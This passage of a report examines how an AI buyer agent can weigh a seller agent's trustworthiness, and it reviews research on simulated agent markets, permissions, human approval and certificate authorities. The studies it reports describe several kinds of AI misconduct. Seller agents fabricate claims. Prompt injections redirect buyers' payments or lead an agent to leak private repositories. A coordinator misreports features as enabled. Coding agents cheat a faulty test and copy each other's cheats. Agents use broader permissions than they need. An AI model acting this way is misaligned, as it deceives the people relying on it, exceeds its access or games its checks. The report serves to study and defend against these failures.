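P may now have signed credentials, an attestation, a score and a stake as evidence about T. The language model P runs on has to read this evidence alongside T's own sales pitch and decide whether to trust T. Researchers have tested how well models do this, mostly in simulated markets where the researchers know which sellers are honest.

### Choosing among sellers

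*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market built at Microsoft in which AI agents acted for up to 100 customers and up to 300 businesses. The customers' agents looked for a restaurant or contractor that offered everything the customer wanted at the lowest price, while the businesses' agents answered questions and made offers. When the researchers gave the customers' agents the three best matches, agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

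When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Every model accepted the first offer it received at least 60 per cent of the time, and some always did. Taking the first offer does no harm if the offers are equally good, but if T replies within a second and a better translator takes an hour, P may never compare the two.

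Some businesses in the experiment advertised invented awards or reviews, spread alarming claims about competitors or tried prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored nearly all of this. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the business that used it. All four models are more than a year old, and the large differences between them suggest that developers can train models to resist crude tricks.

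Models find plausible exaggeration harder to resist. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with two listings for the same product, one honest and one with invented features. Three chose the false listing at least 95 per cent of the time. The fourth did so 80 per cent of the time when the listing had one invented feature, and more often when it had several. The choice was reasonable if the claims were true, which the models could not check. P would be in the same position if it preferred T because of the promise of "secure handling of manuscripts" on T's card.

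Buyers that run on newer models have the same difficulty. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) set up markets for real software tools that retrieve data from Amazon and Instagram. They ran every tool beforehand, so they knew which questions each could answer. A seller agent, told only to get the tool chosen more often, then rewrote each tool's description over many rounds. The buyers, which ran on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, saw only the descriptions.

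With all five models that played the sellers, sellers came to promise data that their tools usually failed to return, though nobody had told them to lie. Four of the models exaggerated mildly, and buyers still found capable tools. When Gemini 3.8 Flash played the sellers, they copied one another until their descriptions were so alike that buyers chose by position in the list. Buyers' success rate fell from 89 to about 30 per cent on Amazon, where a random choice would have succeeded 28 per cent of the time, and from 77 to 40 per cent on Instagram. Tang and colleagues deliberately withheld usage figures and vendors' names, which might have helped the buyers. Even a much cleverer buyer would have struggled with descriptions alone, because the text no longer distinguished good tools from bad ones.

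Agent cards can mislead in the same way. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) lists ten kinds of attack that use a card to manipulate the agent reading it, including false claims about what the seller can do. A model may even repeat a claim that the seller has contradicted. In a case from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a coordinating agent used two others for a backup job. The one it favoured admitted that it had only simulated encryption and copying to the cloud, but the coordinator reported both features as enabled. A single case doesn't show how often this happens.

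### Reading a seller's incentives

A buyer with no record of the seller can still consider what the seller would gain by cheating. This matters most for credence goods, which are services whose quality the buyer can't judge even after receiving them. Car repairs are a common example, and T's promise to keep a secret is another.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated such a market with four sellers and four buyers, all running on GPT-5.1. Each buyer has either a large or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the sellers can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves either kind. The buyer pays whether or not the treatment works and gains 10 if it does. A buyer who stays out of the market earns 1.6.

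In one version, buyers can see which treatment they received, so a seller can't charge for the expensive one and supply the cheap one. The seller can still choose the wrong treatment, but buyers can tell from the prices whether it has a reason to. If it charges 5 for the cheap treatment and 9 for the expensive one, it makes a profit of 3 on either and gains nothing by choosing wrongly. If it charges 4 and 7, it makes 2 on the cheap treatment and 1 on the expensive one, so a selfish seller will give everyone the cheap one. A buyer then pays 4 for a 50 per cent chance of gaining 10, which is worth 1 on average, so the buyer should stay out and take the 1.6.

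The GPT-5.1 buyers did the opposite. In markets that lasted one round, all of them bought when the average prices were 4 and 7, and none did when they were 5 and 9. They seem to have considered how high the prices were rather than the incentives they gave the seller. But the sellers who charged 5 and 9 often intended to cheat too, so the buyers lost nothing by refusing them.

When the game lasted 16 rounds, sellers cut their prices and most buyers entered the market, but the cheating continued. Where buyers couldn't see the treatment or recognise sellers from earlier rounds, sellers with no stated objective gave the cheap treatment to almost every buyer with a large problem. People did so 73 per cent of the time in an earlier laboratory experiment with nearly the same rules. Telling the model to care only about fairness between itself and the buyer cut its rate to 2 per cent.

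Two measures that help people had less predictable effects on the agents. The table gives the share of the possible gains from trade that each group achieved.

| What buyers could do | People | GPT-5.1 sellers with no stated objective |
|---|---|---|
| Neither see the treatment nor recognise sellers | 13% | 47% |
| Recognise sellers from earlier rounds | 14% | 78% |
| See which treatment they received | 34% | 9% |
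| Both | 46% | 50% |

Letting buyers see the treatment helped people but made the agents' market much less efficient. Letting buyers recognise sellers helped in this case, but it reduced the gains from 50 to 19 per cent when the researchers told sellers to maximise their own payoff. The experiment used one model, now several generations old, and only 15 markets for each condition. Buyers also knew only their own dealings, whereas P can read ratings from T's other customers. Still, designers of a marketplace for agents can't assume that rules that work for people will work for agents.

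The fairness instruction was the most effective measure, but T's operator chooses T's instructions, and P could check them only if an attestation covered them. An instruction to be honest also may not be enough if another instruction conflicts with it. In the listings experiment by Yang and colleagues, sellers under pressure to beat their rivals had fabrication rates of 63 to 80 per cent even though they were instructed to be honest.

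### Penalising sellers when nobody can check the truth

A marketplace could instead punish dishonesty by lowering a seller's reputation. It usually can't verify every claim, but it can count complaints, some of which come from satisfied customers by mistake. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of turning complaints into penalties. The most successful was:

*penalty = strength × (1 + 3.6 × reputation) × (complaint rate − 7.5%)*

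Reputation runs from 0 to 1. Sellers are not penalised if their complaint rate is below 7.5 per cent, which protects honest sellers because 5 per cent of satisfied customers in the simulation complained by mistake. Sellers with good reputations face a heavier penalty because the researchers assumed that customers scrutinise trusted sellers less and so complain less often when misled.

Under this rule, honest sellers kept all their sales, compared with 96 per cent under a version of the beta formula and 91 per cent under a flat penalty. The rule also produced the smallest combined loss to misled buyers and honest sellers with each of the four models tested.

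Most of the direct benefit came from steering customers away from dishonest sellers. The penalty alone barely changed what sellers wrote. They became more honest when, after their score fell, ordinary code also added a note to their prompt telling them to reconsider what might have lost them sales. A generic note added at the same moments had almost no effect. T's operator would have to install such a reminder, and could leave it out if it wanted T to cheat.

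The rule stops working when misled customers complain barely more often than satisfied ones, as happens with leaks, which customers may never discover.

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested warrants, which are deposits that sellers stake on individual claims, with GPT-4o as both buyers and sellers. A seller earned $4 from a high-quality item described honestly and $6 from a low-quality item described as high-quality. A seller using a warrant also deposited $8. It lost the deposit if a buyer paid $1 to challenge a false description, which turned the $6 gain into a $2 loss.

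When warrants were available, the average number of false sales per run fell from 46 to 14, while total sales rose from 357 to 462. Without warrants, every seller's answers to questions about its plans indicated that it meant to exploit the end of the game, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it. In tests that put sellers under financial pressure, warrants nearly eliminated false sales when sellers faced higher fees or debts, but made little difference in a price war. Each condition was run only five times, and the results varied widely between runs.

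Buyers in this market always learned the true quality after purchase, and every justified challenge succeeded, so the results don't apply to leaks.

### Knowing whom to trust and acting on it

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested whether identifying an untrustworthy party helps models make better decisions. Five agents negotiated over 20 projects in a row. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. After each negotiation, the agents rated one another in one of three ways. Some used their own criteria. Others followed a rubric of five measures, such as how often an agent cast the vote that sank a deal. The rest listed one another's good and bad actions, and a program used the beta formula to calculate a score from them.

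The researchers counted how often honest agents trusted the saboteur less than anyone else, which would happen about a quarter of the time by chance. In the main experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash did this 98 per cent of the time with its own criteria, but only 74 to 77 per cent with the rubric. Grok 4.1 Fast did it 96 to 97 per cent of the time with the rubric and 75 to 89 per cent with its own criteria. The beta formula came second for both models, at roughly 90 to 95 per cent, so it is the safest choice for an operator who doesn't know which method suits their model.

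But giving the agents these scores did not significantly increase the number of deals. In every negotiation, the four honest agents could have agreed on a deal without the saboteur's vote. Often one of them voted against an acceptable deal to hold out for better terms, and its vote and the saboteur's together blocked the deal. The honest agent almost never noticed that its vote was decisive.

Agents needed advice on how to use the scores. In the version with the largest effect, Grok agents reached a deal in 35.5 per cent of negotiations when they had only the scores from the beta formula, and in 66 per cent when they also had the advice. Random scores with the same advice didn't produce a significant gain, so the information in the scores mattered too. Gemini agents benefited much less, and often disregarded their scores when casting a deciding vote.

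Sarker and colleagues focused on these two models because others either reached agreement almost every time anyway or often accepted deals worse than their own minimum. The agents also had far more evidence than P does, since they had watched one another through many rounds of voting. But P could fail in a similar way, by correctly concluding that T's record doesn't show whether T is discreet and then sending the manuscript anyway because the price is good.

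### Reports from agents that influence one another

P could ask other agents what they think of T. This helps most if they formed their opinions independently, but there is evidence that agents copy one another's behavior.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The rules required them to report a task they couldn't complete and forbade writing code merely to get past the test. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams whose members could read one another's earlier work, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work.

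Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. Among warned agents, 20 per cent cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82 per cent when it was labelled as accepted.

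Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. The cheating did not always last, since all the agents in these networks followed the rules on their next problem. Whether agents copy cheating also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 trials in which it could see a cheat that had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time.

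Agents probably copied the cheat for two reasons. The "accepted" label may have looked like permission, and the cheat showed them how to pass a test that every honest solution failed. Agents don't need such help to write a rating, so their ratings might depend less on what others do. Vaid studied only programming and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results make it unsafe to assume that agents rate independently, but they don't show that agents copy one another's ratings.

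Copying greatly reduces the value of extra reports. Suppose P thinks T is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and asks three advisers who are each right 80 per cent of the time. If all three independently recommend T, the odds that T is reliable are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of over 98 per cent. If two of them repeated the third, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If 15 of T's 19 good ratings were copied from the other four, P would have only four good reports and one bad one, and T's beta score would drop from 0.909 to 0.714.

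Methods for catching Sybil identities would miss this, because the reviewers would be real customers with separate owners and money. If they all run on the same model, the same wording on T's card could mislead all of them into giving similar ratings, even if none had read the others' ratings.

Hiding each rating until the other party has submitted one would help little, because T's fifteenth customer may have read the first 14 ratings before hiring T. P would do better to ask advisers for facts than for opinions. An adviser can report that T delivered 300 pages two days late and left a chapter untranslated, and P can check this against the signed agreement and delivery record. P could also ask which model wrote each review, and treat reviews from the same model as overlapping evidence.

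### Fixed rules or the model's judgement

The publisher could have ordinary code apply fixed rules instead of letting P's model decide. T can't sway such code with flattery or injected instructions, and the publisher can inspect the rules in advance. Code can also correct some of the models' known weaknesses. For instance, it could collect offers until noon before comparing them, so that the fastest seller has no advantage. It also wouldn't skip half of the authentication, as two agents in the Berlin experiment agreed to do.

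The negotiation study also gives some support to formulas. In 15 of 16 comparisons of how often agents reached deals and how much they gained, agents that used the beta formula did about as well as those that used the other methods.

However, rules cover only the situations that somebody foresaw. A rule that required 15 good ratings and a translator's credential would accept T even if the ratings and credential were all for a different kind of translation, a mismatch that a model can detect. A dishonest operator can also buy exactly the record that a public rule requires.

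An agent that follows a badly chosen rule can also repeat the same mistake. When Gemini used the rubric and voted on a proposal from an agent it distrusted, that agent was usually an honest one that bargained hard, not the saboteur. Grok used the same rubric successfully, so the fault was partly in how Gemini applied it.

A model still influences a score calculated by a formula if it supplies the numbers. In the negotiation study, the model decided which actions counted as good or bad before the formula calculated the score. If T persuaded P's model to count the late job as a good one, T's score would rise from 0.909 to 0.955 even though the arithmetic was correct. Code should therefore read signatures, dates, ratings and deposits directly from the records wherever it can.

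The evidence favours dividing the work between code and the model. Code would check whatever has a definite answer and set limits that the model can't change. The model would assess the rest, such as what a credential covers, what the reviews describe and whether T's answers are consistent. It could turn T down or ask for more evidence, but it couldn't waive a failed check. Even with a persuasive message, T could then win only a job that the rules already allowed. But an overly suspicious model would cost the publisher the $500 saving each time it turned away an honest translator.

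The publisher can also test P before relying on it, by giving it the same evidence with the offers in a different order, the sellers' names swapped or the boasts removed from T's card. If P's choice changes, something other than the evidence is influencing it. These tests must use the model P runs, and the publisher should repeat them after every update, because one model's results don't reliably predict another's.

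## Deciding how much to risk

However well P judges the evidence, it won't be certain about T, so it has to weigh what the publisher could gain against what it could lose. Hiring T saves $500 and a leak costs $20,000. On average, the publisher gains by hiring T only if:

*chance of a leak × $20,000 < $500*

T is therefore the better choice if its chance of leaking the manuscript is less than 2.5 percentage points higher than the known firm's. If that firm leaks 1 per cent of manuscripts, T's chance of a leak must be below 3.5 per cent.

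A publisher that couldn't survive a $20,000 loss should set its limit lower. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that organisations with a lot at stake don't rely on averages alone, because one severe failure can outweigh many small gains.

### What 20 jobs without a leak can show

Suppose for now that every leak is discovered, and that each job carries the same risk, independent of the others. If T leaks a fraction *r* of its files, its chance of completing 20 jobs without a leak is (1 − *r*)²⁰. An agent that leaks 5 per cent of its files, twice what P can accept, would still have a clean record 36 per cent of the time. The chance of a clean record falls to 5 per cent only when the leak rate reaches about 14 per cent, so T's record rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates above that. P would need to see about 119 clean jobs to rule out rates above 2.5 per cent.

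The 14 per cent is a cautious upper limit, and T's actual rate is probably lower. But even the beta score of 0.955 for 20 clean jobs implies a 4.5 per cent chance of a leak. The expected loss would then be $909, which is still more than the saving.

Both assumptions are doubtful. The jobs may not be comparable, because T's operator may sell only valuable manuscripts. They may not be independent either, since one break-in at T's server could expose all 20 files. Most leaks may also go undetected. If only one in ten is discovered, an agent that leaked every file would have a 12 per cent chance of a clean record after 20 jobs. T's record would then not rule out any leak rate at 95 per cent confidence, and P would need almost 1,200 clean jobs.

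So the record can't justify sending T the whole manuscript, but P can hire T without trusting it with everything. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that delegating every kind of decision to an agent requires nearly complete trust, while delegating a particular task can be worthwhile even if the agent's aims differ somewhat from one's own.

### Changing the terms

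P could keep back the chapters most valuable to a thief and have the known firm translate them. If this reduces the saving to $400 and the cost of a leak to $2,000, the break-even chance rises to 20 per cent, above even the cautious limit of 14 per cent. Hidden leaks are still a problem, but P can now misjudge T by a wide margin without losing money on average. The main difficulty is knowing which chapters are sensitive. For example, a first chapter that seems harmless might identify the person whose secret is revealed in the last.

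The table compares this with P's other options. It assumes that an enclave adds $100 to T's price, that a judge traces half of all leaks to T and awards the stake to the publisher, and that a contract lets the publisher recover a quarter of its loss on average.

| Terms | Saving | Average loss from a leak | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole manuscript, no conditions | $500 | $20,000 | 2.5% |
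| Sensitive chapters kept back | $400 | $2,000 | 20% |
| Attested enclave | $400 | $20,000 | 2% |
| Stake of $9,527 | $500 | About $15,200 | 3.3% |
| Contract with an identified firm | $500 | $15,000 | 3.3% |
| Refusal | None | None | None |

The enclave makes a leak less likely, but it looks worst in the table because it costs money and doesn't reduce the harm a leak would do. It is worth $100 if it cuts the chance of a leak by more than half a percentage point. It should do that easily if a trustworthy cloud company owns the machine and the code can't send the text out any other way.

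A stake and a contract both deter leaks and compensate for some of them, but they depend on somebody tracing the leak. A stake this large would cost T's operator more than T earns. A contract is cheap, and P can combine it with any of the other terms. Refusal costs the publisher $500 for certain, and is the right choice if T won't accept any terms that make P reasonably confident that the chance of a leak is below break-even.

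### Limits on access, money and time

Withholding chapters is an example of least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle at several levels. For P, the publisher would have to decide which tools P can see, whether each step needs the chosen tool, what P may send and to whom, how much data each tool returns, and how much authority P may pass on.

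Few organisations manage this. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite an analysis that found cloud accounts used only 1 per cent of their permissions. Agents make the problem harder. An ordinary program does a known job, but a language model can do many, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out, so its owner can't easily list in advance which permissions it will need. Owners therefore tend to grant too many. In one reported attack, an instruction planted in a public code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. Read-only access to the one repository it was working on would have prevented this.

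Agents also tend to use more access than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models 544 tasks, each with three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which could do the job. Six models used a broad tool in more than 30 per cent of cases. The best three stayed below 10 per cent, but even they could switch to broad tools when narrow ones failed. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 cases, but switched to one in 13 cases after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. Newer models may be more careful, but the publisher would be safer removing the broad tools than relying on P not to use them.

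Some kinds of access are dangerous mainly in combination. P can read the manuscript, receive text from strangers and send messages outside the company, so an instruction planted in that text could make it send the manuscript away. Parkinson and colleagues propose that no agent should have all three abilities in one session. In their scheme, an agent requests extra access from separate software, and each grant uses up part of an allowance that refills over time. Access uses three times as much of the allowance once the agent has two of the three abilities, and the software always refuses the third. The scheme is still a proposal, with no test of how well it works. P could follow the same principle by negotiating with T while a separate program holds the manuscript and delivers it.

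Spending caps limit what P can lose in payments, but not the damage from a leak. They must cover total spending as well as each payment. The publisher should base them on what it can afford to lose, not on a seller's score, because a score doesn't limit losses. Zhang and colleagues warn that if buyers pay more to sellers with higher scores, a seller that can fake its score can increase the buyers' losses indefinitely.

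A small first order, such as one harmless chapter, lets P test the quality of T's work. It is a poor test of discretion, because T may behave well on small jobs in order to cheat on a large one, which Hu and Rong call "reputation milking". *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that an agent can also improve its record by accepting only easy, low-risk jobs.

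Time limits work for access to a bank account but not to a secret. If P lets T open the manuscript for an hour, T can keep a copy for ever. Parkinson and colleagues therefore treat an agent as still holding sensitive data after its access expires, until its session ends and its owner discards everything it has read. The publisher can clear P's memory in this way, but not T's.

### Human approval

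Requiring an employee to approve P's decisions helps only if the employee reads the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97 per cent of requests for permission. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each tester saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests, and only 13.6 per cent rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 requests. An automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

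Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automatic check the default. The testers were also working in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than with their own projects. But real incidents provide similar evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, and 31 involved requests that didn't make clear what the command would do.

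People seem to consider larger questions more carefully. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it showed them, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that designers should treat a reviewer's attention as a limited resource, because a person can read five requests a day but not 500. This supports asking the employee about releasing the manuscript but not about routine matters.

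The request should name the chapters, the recipient and the possible loss. P shouldn't write it, because T might have influenced P. Ordinary code could instead fill it in from the actual file and address. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

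### Counting shared evidence only once

Suppose T has a score of 0.909, a marketplace badge and a recommendation from another agent. If the marketplace gives the badge to every agent that scores above 0.9, and the other agent recommends T because of the badge, all three are based on the same 20 ratings, so the badge and the recommendation add no reason to hire T beyond the score.

A standard formula estimates how many independent signals a group of *k* related ones is worth:

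*effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)*

Here *ρ* is the average correlation between the signals' errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if the signals always err together. With a correlation of 0.8, three signals count as about 1.15 independent ones. Suppose the odds that T is reliable start even, and three advisers who are each right 80 per cent of the time all say that it is. The probability that T is reliable then rises to about 83 per cent, compared with over 98 per cent if the advisers' errors were independent.

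Asking many models helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent expected of nine independent judges of the same accuracy.

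P usually doesn't know the correlation and can't work it out from the reports alone. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that identical reports may come from separate observations, and that very different ones may come from the same document. Bara also had AI agents write up to 32 reports on a single source, then combined them as if they were independent. The calculated range contained the true value 94 per cent of the time with one report, but only 26 per cent of the time with 32, because the range had become far too narrow.

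Rewording can make repeated evidence more persuasive. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Gemini Pro accepted 11 per cent of false claims about invented people after one report, 59 per cent after three identical copies and all of them after three differently worded reports. When a note showed where the copies came from, Gemini Pro accepted none of the claims, but two other models hardly changed their answers.

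Counting each source once avoids double counting but can discard real evidence. T's 20 ratings come from one registry, but if 20 real customers gave them, they reflect 20 separate experiences. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated that three agreeing reports from one source can be worth between one and three independent reports, depending on how closely their errors are linked. They then told models to count each source once. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly and their estimates got worse.

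P should therefore trace each signal back to the observations behind it. The badge adds evidence if the marketplace also tested T's translations, but not if it is based only on the score.

### Four tiers of risk

Hu and Rong turn these ideas into four tiers, numbered T0 to T3 (the letter has nothing to do with agent T):

- **T0:** For public queries and drafts, an agent can rely on the other party's own description and any credentials it has. Access is read-only, and reputation may guide the choice but mustn't block anyone.
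- **T1:** For small, reversible payments and changes, the parties identify themselves, sign what they intend to do and keep receipts. A modest reputation and a small refundable deposit are enough.
- **T2:** For actions with serious consequences, each transaction needs strong evidence, such as an attestation, a mathematical proof or agreement among several checkers. Access is narrow and temporary, and stakes or insurance match the worst possible loss. Reputation can help rank the candidates but never replaces proof.
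- **T3:** Where lives or other critical interests are at stake, all these protections apply together, along with official credentials, human control, backup agents and limits that nobody can override.

If an agent attempts something too risky for its current tier, the platform blocks the action until the agent passes the stricter checks. Hu and Rong summarise their approach as "start trustless, then relax". P would begin by assuming nothing about T, then accept only the assumptions the job requires.

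They don't say how large a loss belongs in which tier, but the break-even calculation can help. By its own figures, P needs to be 97.5 per cent confident that T won't leak the whole manuscript, but only 80 per cent confident that it won't leak the reduced version. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) also proposes that an agent should need more confidence for more serious actions, and that it should ask when it reaches the limit of its authority.

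The whole manuscript probably belongs in T2, but some of the T2 measures suit it badly. Using several checkers would add more parties who could leak the text. A stake equal to the worst loss would be $20,000, which would cost T's operator about $200 a week, four times its profit. P should choose the measures that address a leak instead of demanding all of them.

### Objections to starting without trust

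The first drawback of this approach is that it takes time and money. If P buys a ten-cent dictionary lookup and has a 5 per cent chance of getting nothing, its expected loss is half a cent. Even AgentValve's cheapest check, at 4 cents, would cost eight times as much. Tomašev and colleagues accept that checks can cost more than a simple task is worth, and would let agents skip them for short, low-risk jobs, as the tiers also allow. For larger jobs, they worry that safety could become a "luxury good" that poorer users can't afford, and that sellers will skip checks to offer lower prices. They therefore want mandatory minimum checks for certain kinds of task, such as handling health data.

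Newcomers may suffer more, since they have no record and may be unable to afford a stake. Hu and Rong would let them start with little access and earn more. This works for judging skill, but it also rewards reputation milking. Starting without trust can still be fairer to newcomers than relying on reputation, because a new translator can run in an attested enclave or accept a manuscript without its sensitive chapters, and neither requires a record.

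A harder objection to answer is that nobody can sort every task by its possible harm in advance. Suppose P sends ten harmless-looking chapters to ten translators that all turn out to belong to one operator. Each transfer would pass as low-risk, but together they would give the operator the book. Tomašev and colleagues note a similar problem for agents that accept work, since a malicious customer can split a harmful job into harmless parts.

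*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Categories that are too broad block safe actions, and ones that are too fine become a burden to maintain. Some evidence suggests that people also care about reversibility. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, 2026), 20 students used an agent for five everyday tasks. They most wanted the agent to get their approval before sending an email, which had only moderate stakes but couldn't be taken back. They were less worried about a high-stakes task whose result they could check.

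This suggests that, by default, P should ask before taking any action the publisher can't undo, and can act freely otherwise. It should also keep a running total of what it has disclosed, and treat recipients as one party unless it has evidence that they are separate. These rules won't catch every harmful combination, and they will sometimes interrupt harmless work. Starting without trust is therefore a good rule for irreversible actions, but it would slow work too much if applied to everything.

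P should hold back the manuscript's sensitive chapters and sign a contract with T's operator if the operator is identifiable and P has no specific reason to suspect it. If T can offer an enclave that meets the conditions above, P could send T the whole text. Otherwise, P should send the whole text to the $900 firm.

### What to demand, and signs of a check for show

A check serves no purpose if no result would change what P does. The publisher can test this by giving P an expired credential, or an attestation for the wrong program, and seeing whether P stops. For each level of harm, the table lists what to demand and a warning sign.

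| Possible harm | Example | What to demand | Sign that the check is for show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $1 | A paid dictionary lookup | A cap on total spending | P looks up the seller's score but buys whatever it is |
| Up to $400 | Translating a published press release | Proof of identity, a signed agreement and payment held until P accepts the work | The payment goes through before anyone has read the translation |
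| About $2,000 | The manuscript without its sensitive chapters | All of the above, a contract with an identified firm, and human approval of the chapters and recipient | The employee approves every request within seconds, or can't see which chapters P will send |
| About $20,000 | The whole manuscript | A contract, and an enclave with reviewed code on a trusted company's machine, or else the known firm | P confirms that an attestation exists but doesn't check which program it covers or who owns the machine |
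| Injury or death | Dosage instructions for a medicine | A licensed and insured organisation, an independent second translation, and a qualified person who must approve the text | The second translator uses the same model, or the person has no power to delay publication |

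## Who oversees issuers, registries and standards

Suppose T shows P a credential from a translators' association. P needs a reason to trust the association before relying on the credential. A national accreditation body might vouch for the association, and a ministry for the accreditation body, but P needs a reason to trust each of them too. The last issuer in the chain has no one to vouch for it. It can sign its own certificate, as the top issuers of web certificates do, but that shows only that it holds its own key.

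In practice the chain ends at a list of accepted keys, called roots, in P's software. The company that supplied the software usually chose them. Somebody also chose to trust EigenTrust's pre-trusted agents, AgentValve's TrustRoots and the chip makers' attestation keys. Cryptography can't make these decisions, so people have to choose the roots, decide what an issuer must do to stay on the list, and remove issuers that fail.

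### How browser makers police certificate authorities

The makers of browsers and operating systems have overseen the issuers of web certificates, called certificate authorities (CAs), since the 1990s. Each maker keeps a list of the CAs whose certificates its software accepts. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, put the number of CAs on a browser's list at about 600 in 2011. Any of these CAs could issue a certificate for any website and the browser would accept it, so every site's security depended on the least secure CA.

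In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) dates the first traces of the break-in to 17 June. DigiNotar noticed 128 false certificates on 19 July and revoked them, and found more over the following days. But the break-in became public only on 29 August, after a user in Iran reported a browser warning about a false certificate for Google's sites. By then DigiNotar's server had received requests from about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99 per cent of them in Iran, to check whether that certificate was still valid. This suggests that somebody was intercepting those users' connections to Google, though ENISA points out that attackers can block or fake such requests.

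Prins counted 531 false certificates. DigiNotar couldn't revoke them all because some were missing from its records. Its status server also returned "good" for certificates it had no record of, which was normal at the time. The only remedy was for browser makers to stop accepting DigiNotar altogether. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) calls this a last resort and lists DigiNotar's silence and the unknown extent of the breach among its reasons. At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla exempted certificates that DigiNotar issued for a government programme. According to the Mozilla post as quoted on Launchpad, a site for software developers, the government had judged that the hackers hadn't compromised these certificates, but it withdrew that assessment after auditing DigiNotar. Mozilla then ended the exemption, and DigiNotar went bankrupt.

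Browser makers later removed two much larger CAs, Symantec and Entrust:

| CA | Evidence | Who decided | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | Hundreds of false certificates, and a company that had kept quiet about them | Browser makers, including Mozilla | Days from the public disclosure, but more than ten weeks from the break-in |
| Symantec | Certificates that broke industry rules, and partner organisations that issued certificates without proper oversight | Google's Chrome team, after a public debate | 21 months from the public complaint in January 2017 to full removal |
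| Entrust | Six years of public incident reports and unkept promises to improve | Google's Chrome team | Four and a half months from the announcement in June 2024 until Chrome refused new certificates |

The larger the CA, the more websites stop working when a browser removes it. ENISA noted that Comodo, a CA with about a quarter of the market, had suffered a similar attack a few months before DigiNotar, and that CAs of that size were arguably too large to fail. Chrome therefore removed Symantec in stages. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set deadlines for website owners to replace their certificates, and Symantec decided to sell the business to a competitor, DigiCert. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the removal as a consensus among browser makers. With Entrust, Chrome rejected only certificates issued after the cut-off and accepted existing ones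 until they expired.

No court or regulator made these decisions. According to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), Chrome's policy requires a CA's value to users to exceed the risk of keeping it, which leaves Google plenty of discretion. But the evidence was public, and others had reached similar conclusions. A few hours before Google's announcement, Ristić's *Entrust in Trouble* (2024) described years of problems between Entrust and other browser makers. A company that disagreed with Google could also set Chrome to accept Entrust on its own computers.

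Certificate transparency, which Google's engineers designed after the DigiNotar attack, makes such evidence easier to find. A CA submits each new certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates without these timestamps. Each log also publishes a hash that covers all its entries, so its operator can't quietly delete one. The logs don't check whether a certificate is correct, but the owner of a web address can search them for certificates it never requested. The timestamps also stop a CA from backdating certificates, and Chrome used them to tell Entrust's old certificates from its new ones.

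### What carries over to agents

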